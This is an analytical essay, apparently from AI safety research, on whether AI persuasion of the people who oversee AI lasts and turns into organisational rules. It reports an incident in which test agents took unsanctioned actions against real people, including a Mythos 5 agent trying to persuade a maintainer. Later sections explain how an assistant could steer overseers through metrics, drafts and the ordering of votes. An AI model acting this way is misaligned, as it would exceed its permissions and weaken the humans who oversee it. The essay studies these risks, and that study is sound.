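AISI's August 2026 *Incident Report* says agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The Hacker News reports that a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, and that AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

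Later accounts from AISI and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, almost certainly describe this same incident, though they could be read as describing separate ones. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions a model that tried to persuade a maintainer that summer, but doesn't name the model in that passage. FAR.AI refers to Mythos 5 and a maintainer but doesn't mention AISI. The Hacker News links the two accounts by naming both the model and the tester.

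The maintainer was in a similar position to an overseer who reviews an AI system's code, except that the maintainer did not know about the test. The agent tried to persuade this human gatekeeper and failed. It is less clear how safe such gatekeepers are in general, because someone else had read the code and raised the alarm. Without that warning, the maintainer might not have refused. The agent was trying to solve its exercise, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it wanted to weaken anyone's control over AI.

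### What 1.5 million conversations show

Ordinary users have no formal authority over the AI systems they talk to, but there are enough of them for researchers to measure rare effects. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. The researchers, who include Anthropic staff and a University of Toronto professor, looked for what they call disempowerment, where a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. Anthropic counts the potential for disempowerment as severe when the AI's role is so extensive that it fundamentally compromises the person's judgement.

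According to The Decoder, about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example when Claude enthusiastically confirmed a speculative theory. The rate was 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions, such as sending a partner a confrontational message exactly as Claude wrote it. Milder forms appeared in about 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

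The rates measure only potential effects. The researchers read conversations and had no information about users' lives afterwards, so they could not count how many people ended up with a false belief or made a decision they would not otherwise have made. Some users wrote that they had acted on Claude's output, and a few expressed regret, but the researchers had only these accounts and could not know what the same users would have done without Claude.

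Users' ratings were a poor warning sign. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message they regretted. But users who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations highly. An overseer who had picked up a false belief from a model might be just as satisfied.

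In most of these cases, users asked Claude what they should do or whether they were wrong, and usually accepted the answer without objecting. Claude was not pushing an agenda, so this is closer to deference than to manipulation. Training can encourage such deference. The researchers found that a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, sometimes rated an answer with disempowerment potential above one without it, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

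At a rate of 1 in 1,300, an overseer who has 20 conversations with a model every working day, or about 5,000 a year, would have about four with severe potential for reality distortion. An engineer asking about test results would probably have fewer, because the highest rates were in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, and vulnerable users were at greater risk. The potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or their topics had changed.

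### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The strongest evidence for small effects comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an experiment that measured what people believed afterwards. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and offered web search, voice input and other features of commercial products. Participants used it for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks, and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

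The first group used an ordinary chatbot. The second used one with a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This chatbot was supposed to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, and at most once in a relevant session. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

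Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.069, so the result is barely distinguishable from no effect. The single open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move the same person to about the 64th percentile. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted them by about 21.

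The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of its conversations, and after five weeks it had raised the subject with only a third of the participants assigned to it. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60% of its group. They had picked the subject partly because it comes up easily in talk about jobs and money. By comparison, conversations about abortion made up 0.04% of the total.

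Lack of exposure does not explain everything, though. Being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on the people it actually reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The researchers' own figure, from unrounded data, is 0.068, twice the overall effect but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. One likely reason is that a passing remark is weak persuasion. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. Timing may also matter. The overall effect was 0.099 among participants who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, but these people also differed from the rest in what they chose to discuss, so timing may not explain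 the larger effect.

In a side experiment during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to present social media more positively, and for the others it gave a balanced account of the pros and cons. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101 standard deviations, about 60% of the original.

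| What participants did | What the chatbot did | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the chatbot for whatever they liked over eight weeks | Slipped in arguments about basic income where they fitted | 0.034 |
| The same, counting only people the arguments reached | The same | 0.068 |
| Discussed social media because the researchers paid them to | Covertly favoured social media | 0.168 |
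| Had one conversation about basic income | Openly argued against their view | 0.36 |

With its balanced comparison group and later follow-up, the side experiment comes close to measuring retained influence, although it recorded opinions and not decisions.

Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased or was trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although their actual use did not measurably fall. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that wanted larger effects would have to argue more openly or more often, which would make it easier to catch.

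### Staff who use a model all day

The effect was small, but it would probably be larger among staff who consult a model all day about the subject at issue. The covert chatbot could show its bias only when a conversation about recipes or holidays turned to economics. An engineer who asks a model to help design safety tests for its successor is already discussing the relevant subject, so every answer could reflect the model's bias.

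More opportunities alone would not produce a large effect. If the covert chatbot had reached everyone and its remarks had worked equally well on all of them, the overall shift would have risen only to about 0.07. The bigger difference is that the engineer wants a full answer and reads it carefully. That makes the social media discussions a closer match than the eight weeks of ordinary use, because they were about the right subject and the chatbot's lean was hidden. On that reasoning, 0.168 is a better starting guess for staff than 0.034.

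It is only a starting guess. Safety staff know far more about their subject than most voters know about basic income, and they can check a model's claims against test results. They also have colleagues who may disagree with them, as Lemoine's did. But the covert effect in the field experiment was no weaker among people with stronger initial views. Engineers also make many choices about details on which they have no view yet, and Anthropic's analysts followed the agent most on such details.

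The effect of repeated persuasion is harder to judge. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third's views changed no more. This counts against the idea that small nudges simply add up. But both averages are tiny compared with the hundreds of conversations an engineer might have in two months, and we can't tell from this experiment what happens at that level.

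Staff might also notice a model's bias more easily because they have seen so many of its answers. On average, the volunteers did notice something. Anthropic's analysts did not, but they had far less time with the agent, and a biased choice of statistical method is harder to spot than a chatbot that keeps bringing up basic income.

### The dispute over real-world effects

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that models are strong persuaders once a conversation begins, and can beat even champion debaters. Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside experiments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter, including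 the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning. Making the argument almost free thus saves only about a quarter to a half of the total.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in politics and on social media and found hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about conversations with AI, because these were advertisements and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Better evidence comes from a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand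 voters targeted.

AI persuasion has worked outside the laboratory in at least one case. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert experiment in which researchers from Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts were more successful at this than about 98% of the forum's users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The result still fits Simon's argument, because people on that forum had already offered their attention.

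Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to laboratory results. Linch estimates that current systems are somewhere between an average person and an average professional at real-world persuasion. One reason is that industries built on persuasion have adopted language models no faster than other office work, whereas software engineers adopted them very quickly. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, still argues that persuasion beyond the best human level is reasonably likely to arrive soon and could be central to many of the earliest ways an AI might take control. According to a note in the essay, such persuasion is now somewhat less likely to come before fully automated AI research.

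Much of the argument that AI systems have little effect on what people think depends on the difficulty of getting people's attention. Overseers already pay attention to a model as part of their job, and they choose to ask it about their work. Simon's other obstacle, that people resist changing settled views, applies only where an overseer has a settled view.

Human technical advisers often exaggerate threats in their own field or have political biases, and they influence the people they advise. Governments have still coped, partly because decision-makers know about these biases and listen to several advisers. If AI advisers end up in a similar position, their biases may also be a manageable nuisance.

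The comparison with human advisers becomes weaker as AI advisers get better and more common. A laboratory director might have an AI assistant that has given good advice on two hundred small matters and now recommends dropping an expensive monitoring test. The director might ask two colleagues, who consult the same model and agree, and then ask the assistant for the best case against its own recommendation and get a feeble one. No human adviser has that much control over what everyone in the room reads. The assistant would not need to be unusually eloquent, because the director would be persuaded mostly by its record of being right. The comparison holds only as long as the director can judge the advice without the model's help.

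Researchers who study whether AI persuasion could weaken human control of AI disagree about how serious the threat is. *Persuasion Undermining Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), a FAR.AI study, defines the threat as AI communication that may influence human decisions in a way that compromises the development, containment, oversight or governance of AI systems. The system need not intend this, so an unintentional bias could qualify. Levy and colleagues asked a selected group of researchers to estimate the risk in several scenarios and got very mixed answers about which were the most dangerous, which they attribute to different views of how effective AI persuasion is. The survey records this uncertainty but does not fill the gap in measurements of real overseers.

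## Do changed beliefs last after the system is gone?

Changed beliefs can last for months after a conversation with an AI system, but most of the change fades. In the longest follow-up so far, about a seventh of the shift in people's political attitudes remained after five to ten months. Habits of judgement may not fade in the same way. People who worked with a biased system kept making its errors after researchers switched it off, but were observed for only minutes afterwards. None of these experiments studied overseers, so we don't know how long a belief lasts when someone relies on it at work every week.

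### How researchers measure retention

Retention is the share of an immediate change in belief that is still measurable later. To measure it, researchers randomly assign some people to a conversation in which an AI system argues for a position, and others to a neutral conversation or to none. Everyone rates their agreement with the position before, immediately afterwards, and again weeks or months later.

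Retention = (persuaded group − control group, later) / (persuaded group − control group, straight afterwards)

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50 on a 100-point scale. Right after the conversation, the persuaded group averages 60 and the control group still averages 50, so the effect is 10 points. A month later, the persuaded group averages 56 and the control group has risen to 52, perhaps because the subject has been in the news. The effect is now 4 points, so retention is 40%. Without a control group, the researchers would have attributed 6 points to the conversation and put retention at 60%.

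Some people never answer the second survey, and they may differ from those who do. For example, if 400 of 1,000 persuaded people still hold their new view after a month, the true retention rate is 40%. But if 80% of those 400 reply and only 50% of the other 600 do, the researchers hear from 320 who kept the view and 300 who dropped it, so retention looks like 52%. Researchers can't recover what the missing people think, but they can check whether equal shares of each group in the study replied, give more weight to respondents who resemble the missing people, or calculate how large the distortion could be in the worst case.

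The problem gets worse when taking part in a study requires more effort. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with a language model once a week for four weeks. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four sessions and 770 (29%) passed the quality checks. People who complete four compulsory debates with a chatbot are probably more patient than average, and may also be more open to it.

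People may also remember the rating they gave straight after the conversation and repeat it to be consistent, which would make the change in belief look more lasting than it is. A control group does not remove this distortion, because its members would be repeating ratings that had not shifted in the first place.

### What remains after one month and after ten

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers re-contacted participants from the first experiment after a month and found that 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained for one chat and 42% for a second. Both remaining effects were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Similarly, in the eight-week field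 experiment on covert persuasion, about 60% of the shift in views on social media remained after three weeks.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. AI models and human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, argued for UK policies in text chats with online survey participants. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 of the 4,055 people in the policy experiments (69%) rated their views again, most of them about ten months after the conversation.

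Among the people who returned, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, which the researchers report as 14% of the original. The 95% confidence interval for the later effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original 12.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, with an interval of −1.1 to 1.9, so it may have disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not register the follow-up in advance, but they analysed it with the statistical models they had registered for the main experiments. Participants in the AI and human groups returned at equal rates, and AI's lead over the human persuaders remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in who returned. These checks give stronger support to the claim that AI's effect outlasted the humans' than to the exact figure of 14%.

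An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness. Participants might tell researchers what they seem to want to hear right after a chat, but they have little reason to keep doing so ten months later. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections. Psychologists would usually expect opinions formed that way to fade faster, but the share of the original effect that remained was at least as large for AI as for humans.

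The one-month and ten-month results together suggest that fading slows down. If beliefs faded at a constant rate, a group that kept 40% of a change after one month would keep about 0.01% after ten (0.4 to the tenth power). The ten-month result was 14%, which is much higher, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues. Most of the shift seems to disappear within weeks, and the small remainder is more stable. In Oberman's equation, a person's reliance on an advisor fades by a fixed share each round. If beliefs follow the pattern in these studies, an equation of that form would underestimate how much of a change lasts in the long run.

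A remaining shift of 1.9 points would change few decisions. It would matter mainly for someone already close to undecided, or for a group large enough that a small change alters the majority view.

### A second chance to donate

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour in a separate experiment. Participants talked to an AI model or a professional canvasser about the charity Save the Children, and could then give it any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI conversations raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, participants who came back received another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI conversations nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

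The gap between AI and the canvassers was not detectable at follow-up, but it may not have been zero. The estimate was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, compared with 14.7 pence originally. A lead of a few pence could have survived, but one of the original size did not. Some people may also have felt that they had already done their share. The charity kept the first donations whatever the donors later thought.

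This test is more relevant to retained influence than the attitude survey because it measures a new decision made without the persuader. The conditions also favoured fading, since the participants had one ten-minute conversation about a small sum of money and nothing in the following months required them to think about it again.

### Changes that seem not to fade

Two other experiments found no fading after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) measured 400 people's willingness to accept that they might be wrong. The treated group's advantage was 0.187 points both straight after the dialogue and 14 days later. A direct test of the difference between these two effects, which is the right way to look for fading, gave an interval for the loss of −0.092 to 0.091. The best estimate is therefore that nothing faded, but the data are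 also compatible with a loss or gain of about half the effect.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report that a chatbot's effect on people's moral judgments grew over about two weeks. Their final sample was 53 young adults from the University of Hong Kong, who rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. After four of the ratings, participants spent five minutes discussing the act with a chatbot that secretly pushed their rating down if it was above 5 and up if it was below 5. After the other four, they chatted with a neutral bot about subjects such as cats and dogs. They rated each act again straight afterwards, and 47 of them rated the acts again about two weeks later.

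The researchers calculated how far each person had moved in the chatbot's direction, as a share of their original rating. The average was 8.7% straight after the conversations and 15.8% two weeks later, but there are several reasons to doubt that the effect grew.

The paper's tests do not detect a further shift in ratings after the chatbot was gone. Among the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed towards stricter judgements, the average rating went from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. When it pushed towards leniency, the average went from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. The first change was statistically significant in both cases, but the second was not (p > 0.999 and p = 0.69). These results support the conclusion that the ratings stayed where the chatbot had moved them.

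The chatbot also always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Someone who gives an act an 8 one day is more likely to give it a 7 than a 9 a fortnight later, a pattern called regression to the mean. To check for this, Teng and colleagues split the neutral conversations by starting rating. High ratings in that group fell over the two weeks (p = 0.005), while the high ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. It also means that the gap between the persuaded and unpersuaded ratings narrowed rather than grew.

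The evidence that some effect lasted for two weeks doesn't depend on excluding outliers, but it does come from a very small group. For the percentage measure, the researchers dropped two people who were more than two standard deviations from the average. In a sample of 53, one would expect two or three people to be that far out by chance, so the cut-off removes fairly ordinary variation. Without those two, the difference from the neutral condition at two weeks has a p-value of 0.043, close enough to the usual limit of 0.05 that a couple of people could move it to either side. For the lenient ratings, the researchers kept all 47 people who returned and still found a lasting change.

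These results do not contradict the political follow-ups. They cover two weeks, and much of a change that lasts two weeks could be gone after ten months.

### Errors that people keep making

In the experiments so far, participants gave their opinion on a topic and later gave their opinion on the same topic again. An overseer's work also depends on habits of judgement, such as treating certain test results as worrying. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people pick up such a habit from a biased system and keep it when the system is gone.

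Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from images of tissue. Each image was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. People could do this almost perfectly on their own. Some participants saw a label, supposedly from an AI system, marking each sample as positive or negative. The labels were always wrong for one kind of sample, such as those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right for the rest. After a set number of samples, the labels disappeared and these participants continued without them.

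Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the procedure with 243 people in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. One group worked alone throughout. Some of the people who saw the labels had first read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the samples on which the system was always wrong.

| Experiment | Group | Errors in the first phase | Errors in the second phase, with no AI |
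|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | Biased AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, second experiment | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2026, third experiment | Biased AI without a warning, then alone | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, third experiment | Biased AI with a warning, then alone | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, third experiment | Alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

The retention formula also works for errors. In the 2026 experiment, the unwarned group's error rate was 31 percentage points higher than the control group's while the AI was on, and 18 points higher after it was off. That is a retention of 58%, but the whole session took about 13 minutes. After the AI was off, the warned group's error rate was 15%, which was not reliably different from the control group's 6%. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that the warning helped. But the warned group's rate was not reliably different from the unwarned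 group's 24% either, so the benefit is uncertain.

In another of the 2023 experiments, people's error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the AI was switched off, even though the screen told them it was off. About 81% of the participants in that experiment said they had noticed the AI making mistakes. Practising alone first did not protect a second group, whose error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the biased labels appeared.

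Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remain. People may have stopped looking closely while they had the labels and needed time to start again. Or they may have learned a new rule from the labels, such as that a sample with slightly more light cells is still positive. If people only needed time to adjust, the errors should have gone down steadily once they worked alone.

Results from new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells support the second explanation. These samples had no right answer, and the AI had never labelled any of them. People who had worked with the biased system still tended to classify them in the direction of its bias. In the 2023 experiment with the explicit on-and-off messages, they did so in 74% of cases, compared with 53% for people who had not yet seen the labels. Both explanations could be partly true, since errors in the other experiments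 fell substantially when the labels went away.

People extended the pattern in the labels to samples they had never seen, even though the labels came with no reasons. This complicates the idea that deference has little lasting effect because people who merely defer learn no reasoning they could apply to new questions.

Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard, told Scientific American (*Humans Absorb Bias from AI*) that the study's psychological design was "almost flawless" but that it had very limited implications for physicians, because it tested neither trained professionals nor real diagnostic software. Vicente and Matute cite some evidence from professionals, a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. A case study cannot rule out other causes as well as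 a randomised experiment can. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes experiments in several other domains and reports the same general pattern, that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI become more biased themselves.

### How a habit differs from an opinion

An opinion answers a particular question. If a chatbot persuades someone that the state should own the railways, they can state that view, remember that they used to think otherwise, and look up the opposing arguments. A habit of judgement applies to a whole class of cases. The participants who misread tissue samples had no statement to reconsider, and each sample felt like a fresh decision.

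Surveys may therefore miss habits. Vicente and Matute's participants could presumably have said which colour meant disease, since they had passed a test on the rule. Their errors appeared only when they applied it. Similarly, an overseer might sincerely say that rare failures matter as much as average performance, but still skim the rare failures because they came last in six months of summaries.

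Habits also get more practice than opinions. Few people state a view on railway ownership twice in a year, whereas a safety reviewer may make the same kind of judgement twenty times a week. Practice could keep a habit alive long after an opinion would have faded. It could also correct the habit, if the reviewer finds out which judgements were wrong. In the tissue experiments, participants working alone saw only the samples and got no such feedback. Many of an overseer's decisions also bring little feedback, because a decision not to run a test seldom reveals what the test would have found.

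### When a belief becomes a premise

Guingrich and colleagues' account of belief offloading suggests another reason why a belief that someone uses may outlast one that they merely state. They propose that acting on a belief strengthens it, which leads to more action. They give three conditions for belief offloading: uptake (taking the belief from the system), formation (reasoning from it or acting on it) and integration (continuing to do so).

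They call a belief that arises from an earlier offloaded belief "non-basic". In their example, someone lets an AI system decide which news sources are reliable and later forms many beliefs by trusting those sources without checking. The system's output didn't cover most of these later beliefs.

Beliefs that people derive from another belief could survive even if the original one fades. Suppose an AI system persuades an engineer that a certain benchmark is a good measure of honesty in language models. The engineer uses it to compare three training methods and concludes that the second is best. A year later the engineer has lost faith in the benchmark but still prefers the second method, having forgotten why. Researchers who surveyed the engineer only about the benchmark would wrongly conclude that the system's influence had disappeared.

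This mechanism is plausible but untested. Guingrich and colleagues list as an open question whether anything measurable predicts which beliefs will go from uptake to integration. Each experiment covers only part of their definition. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that beliefs can last for months, but only by asking the same questions again. Vicente and Matute showed that people act on a learned bias and extend it to new cases, but only within one session. None of the experiments randomly assigned some people to reason from a new belief and others only to state it, which would show whether using a belief makes it last.

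The evidence on whether beliefs spread is also mixed. The results with equally balanced tissue samples suggest that a bias can extend to closely related cases. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, which should be closely tied to how immoral the act was. The chatbot shifted these ratings slightly at first, but by the percentage measure the effect was no longer detectable after two weeks (p = 0.62). Using a belief can also expose its faults. If the engineer's favourite training method keeps producing models that lie, people will start to doubt both the method and the benchmark, whereas an opinion that someone only states in surveys is never tested this way.

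### What the experiments leave out

No study here follows people through months of working with an AI system and then measures what they believe after it is gone. The conversations behind the one-month and ten-month results lasted about 9 and 14 minutes. Carrillo and colleagues gave participants four sessions but took the last measurement straight after the fourth, so they measured the effects of repeated contact but not how much remained afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest future research on repeated conversation, because it might sustain the effect or build it up. If someone consults a model every day, its influence may never start to fade, since each new answer arrives before the effect of the last has worn off. Once the system is gone, their beliefs could fade as quickly as a survey participant's, or months of repetition could have made them firmer.

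The studies also recruited online survey-takers, psychology students and young adults from one university rather than overseers, and most participants had no stake in the subject. Overseers know much more about their field, which should make a weak argument less persuasive to them. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, AI was still more persuasive than humans among people who knew more about an issue, by 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew relatively little. That comparison covers only the immediate effect, so it does not show whether experts keep a changed belief for longer. They might, because they have more uses for it, or they might drop it sooner because they meet more evidence against it.

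Finally, none of the experiments tested the effect of removing the system, which would require taking it away from a random half of its regular users and leaving it with the rest. In the political experiments, the persuasion stopped for everyone when the chat ended, and in the tissue experiments, no group kept the biased labels through both phases. Researchers could therefore compare people who had been exposed to the system with people who had not, but could not measure the effect of removing it. Participants in the political studies could also keep using commercial chatbots in the following months, including the models that had persuaded them.

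Withdrawing a system from use could provide some evidence, but only if someone measures people's judgements before they start using it and after it is gone. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing software in 2020. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Scientific American that police officials there may have absorbed the software's likely bias over years of use. That is a reasonable guess, but without a record of how the officials made decisions before they had the software, it is hard to tell what they learned from it and what they already believed.

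## How does influence become an organisation's policy?

An AI system's influence becomes an organisation's policy when people turn its recommendation into a rule that others follow without consulting the system. Most of a change in someone's beliefs fades within months, but a rule applies in full until someone revisits it. As the recommendation goes from draft to rule, the organisation can also lose the record of where it came from and what the alternatives were.

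### From a draft to a rule

Suppose a safety engineer at an AI laboratory asks an assistant how the company should decide whether a new model is safe to release. The assistant writes a three-page draft that recommends releasing any model whose average failure rate over all test prompts is below 5%. The draft also describes two alternatives, a limit on the failure rate in the worst category of prompts and a review by outside testers, and warns that an average can hide a dangerous weakness. At this stage, the engineer knows that the assistant wrote the draft and can read the case for all three options.

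The engineer then cuts the draft down to a one-page memo for the release committee, keeping the recommendation and its two best reasons. The engineer reduces the alternatives to a sentence or drops them, because a memo with arguments for three options is hard to act on. The engineer signs the memo and doesn't mention the assistant, though not necessarily to hide its role. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial also left their agent out of their explanations.

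In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called this kind of loss uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The people who receive it cannot check the reasoning, so they have to decide how much to trust the person who did it. The release committee trusts the engineer, but part of the judgement in the memo came from the assistant.

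The committee discusses the memo for twenty minutes and approves it by four votes to one. The minutes record the result and perhaps the dissenter's objection, but not the options that nobody raised. Someone then writes the rule, which allows the company to release a model if its average failure rate is below 5%. The rule keeps the exact number from the draft but leaves out the warning about weak spots.

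The first model released under the rule causes no trouble, and the team behind the second cites that release as a precedent. The rule now has a reason behind it that the assistant never gave, which is that it worked last time. This reason is weak because the first model might have passed under any of the three options. A year later the company hires new reviewers and trains them to calculate the average, using a dashboard that displays it. They have never heard of a worst-category limit, so they don't know there was a choice.

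Each handover is also a chance to catch a bad recommendation. A colleague might read the memo and ask about weak spots, or the dissenter might get the warning into the rule. If each of three steps (the memo, the vote and the drafting of the rule) has a 30% chance of catching the problem, the recommendation gets through without its warning about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). A company with careful reviewers would do better, but reviewers can spot a false statement more easily than an option that was left out.

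### What a vote does to a small shift

A committee can turn a small shift in its members' views into a larger shift in its decisions. If five members vote independently and each approves with probability *p*, the chance that at least three approve is

P(majority) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five approvals. The first has a 10 because there are ten ways to pick three members out of five. With *p* at 0.5, the chance of a majority is 50%. If the system raises each member's chance of approving by 10 points, to 60%, the terms come to 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, and the chance of a majority rises by about 18 points, to about 68%.

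With fifteen members, each with a 60% chance of approving, the chance of a majority would be 79%. A committee magnifies a weak nudge when its members are undecided, but dampens it when most already lean firmly one way. If each member's chance of approving rises from 10% to 20%, for example, the chance of a majority in a committee of five rises only from about 1% to 6%. The magnification also depends on members voting independently. If four of the five copy the chair, the committee's chance of approving is the same as the chair's, 60%.

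Now suppose the committee votes ten months later, when 14% of the shift remains, as in the longest follow-up of political persuasion. Each member then has a 51.4% chance of approving the rule, and the chance of a majority is about 53%. If the committee votes on the first day instead, the rule has a 68% chance of passing. Once passed, it does not weaken as the members' opinions drift back, so a year later they could still be applying it even if each was again equally likely to vote for or against it.

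This head start lasts only until someone reopens the question. Suppose the chance of someone reopening it is one in five each year, whichever way the first vote went, and the committee then decides free of the system's influence. After three years, the chance that nobody has reopened it is about 51% (0.8³), so the early vote still makes the rule about 9 percentage points more likely to be in force (0.51 × 18). By comparison, the persuasion would shift a vote held ten months later by 3 points.

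The reopening rate is invented, and the 14% comes from members of the public rather than committees. Still, the calculation suggests that waiting between reading a system's advice and voting on a permanent rule would be an easy precaution. It would help less if members kept consulting the same system while they waited.

### Steering decisions through their premises

An organisation can steer its members' decisions without making those decisions for them. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises. Some premises are factual, such as that a model failed on 4% of its test prompts. Others concern values, such as that a failure rate below 5% is acceptable. Nobody has time to work out every premise, so people take most of them from their training, manuals and colleagues. Whoever supplies the premises can leave the decision to someone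 else and still have a good idea of how it will turn out.

A metric is one such premise. In the earlier example of two committees, the choice of metric alone determined whether to release a model that failed on 22% of prompts in its worst category. A threshold can also determine the decision, because a model with a 4% failure rate passes a 5% limit but fails a 3% limit. If nobody has a strong argument for either limit, the one in the draft has a good chance of staying.

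The agenda can matter even when nobody's preferences change. Imagine three committee members who have to choose between releasing a model now, releasing it with extra monitoring, and delaying it:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release now | Monitor | Delay |
| B | Monitor | Delay | Release now |
| C | Delay | Release now | Monitor |

Suppose that in a committee of three, two members prefer releasing now to monitoring, two prefer monitoring to delay, and two prefer delay to releasing now. If the chair holds a vote between two of the options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. An assistant that drafts the agenda could therefore determine the result by choosing the order of the votes. Preferences probably don't often form a circle like this in a committee of three. A more common problem is that an option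 left off the agenda gets no votes.

A premise also affects more decisions than a recommendation about a single case. An assistant that persuades a committee to release one model affects only that release, but if it persuades the committee to adopt a metric, it affects every later release, including those of models that did not exist when the assistant was in use. People do question premises, though, especially ones that lead to absurd conclusions. A reviewer who happened to see the 22% would probably object to the release, even if the rule allowed it.

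### How long an arbitrary norm lasts

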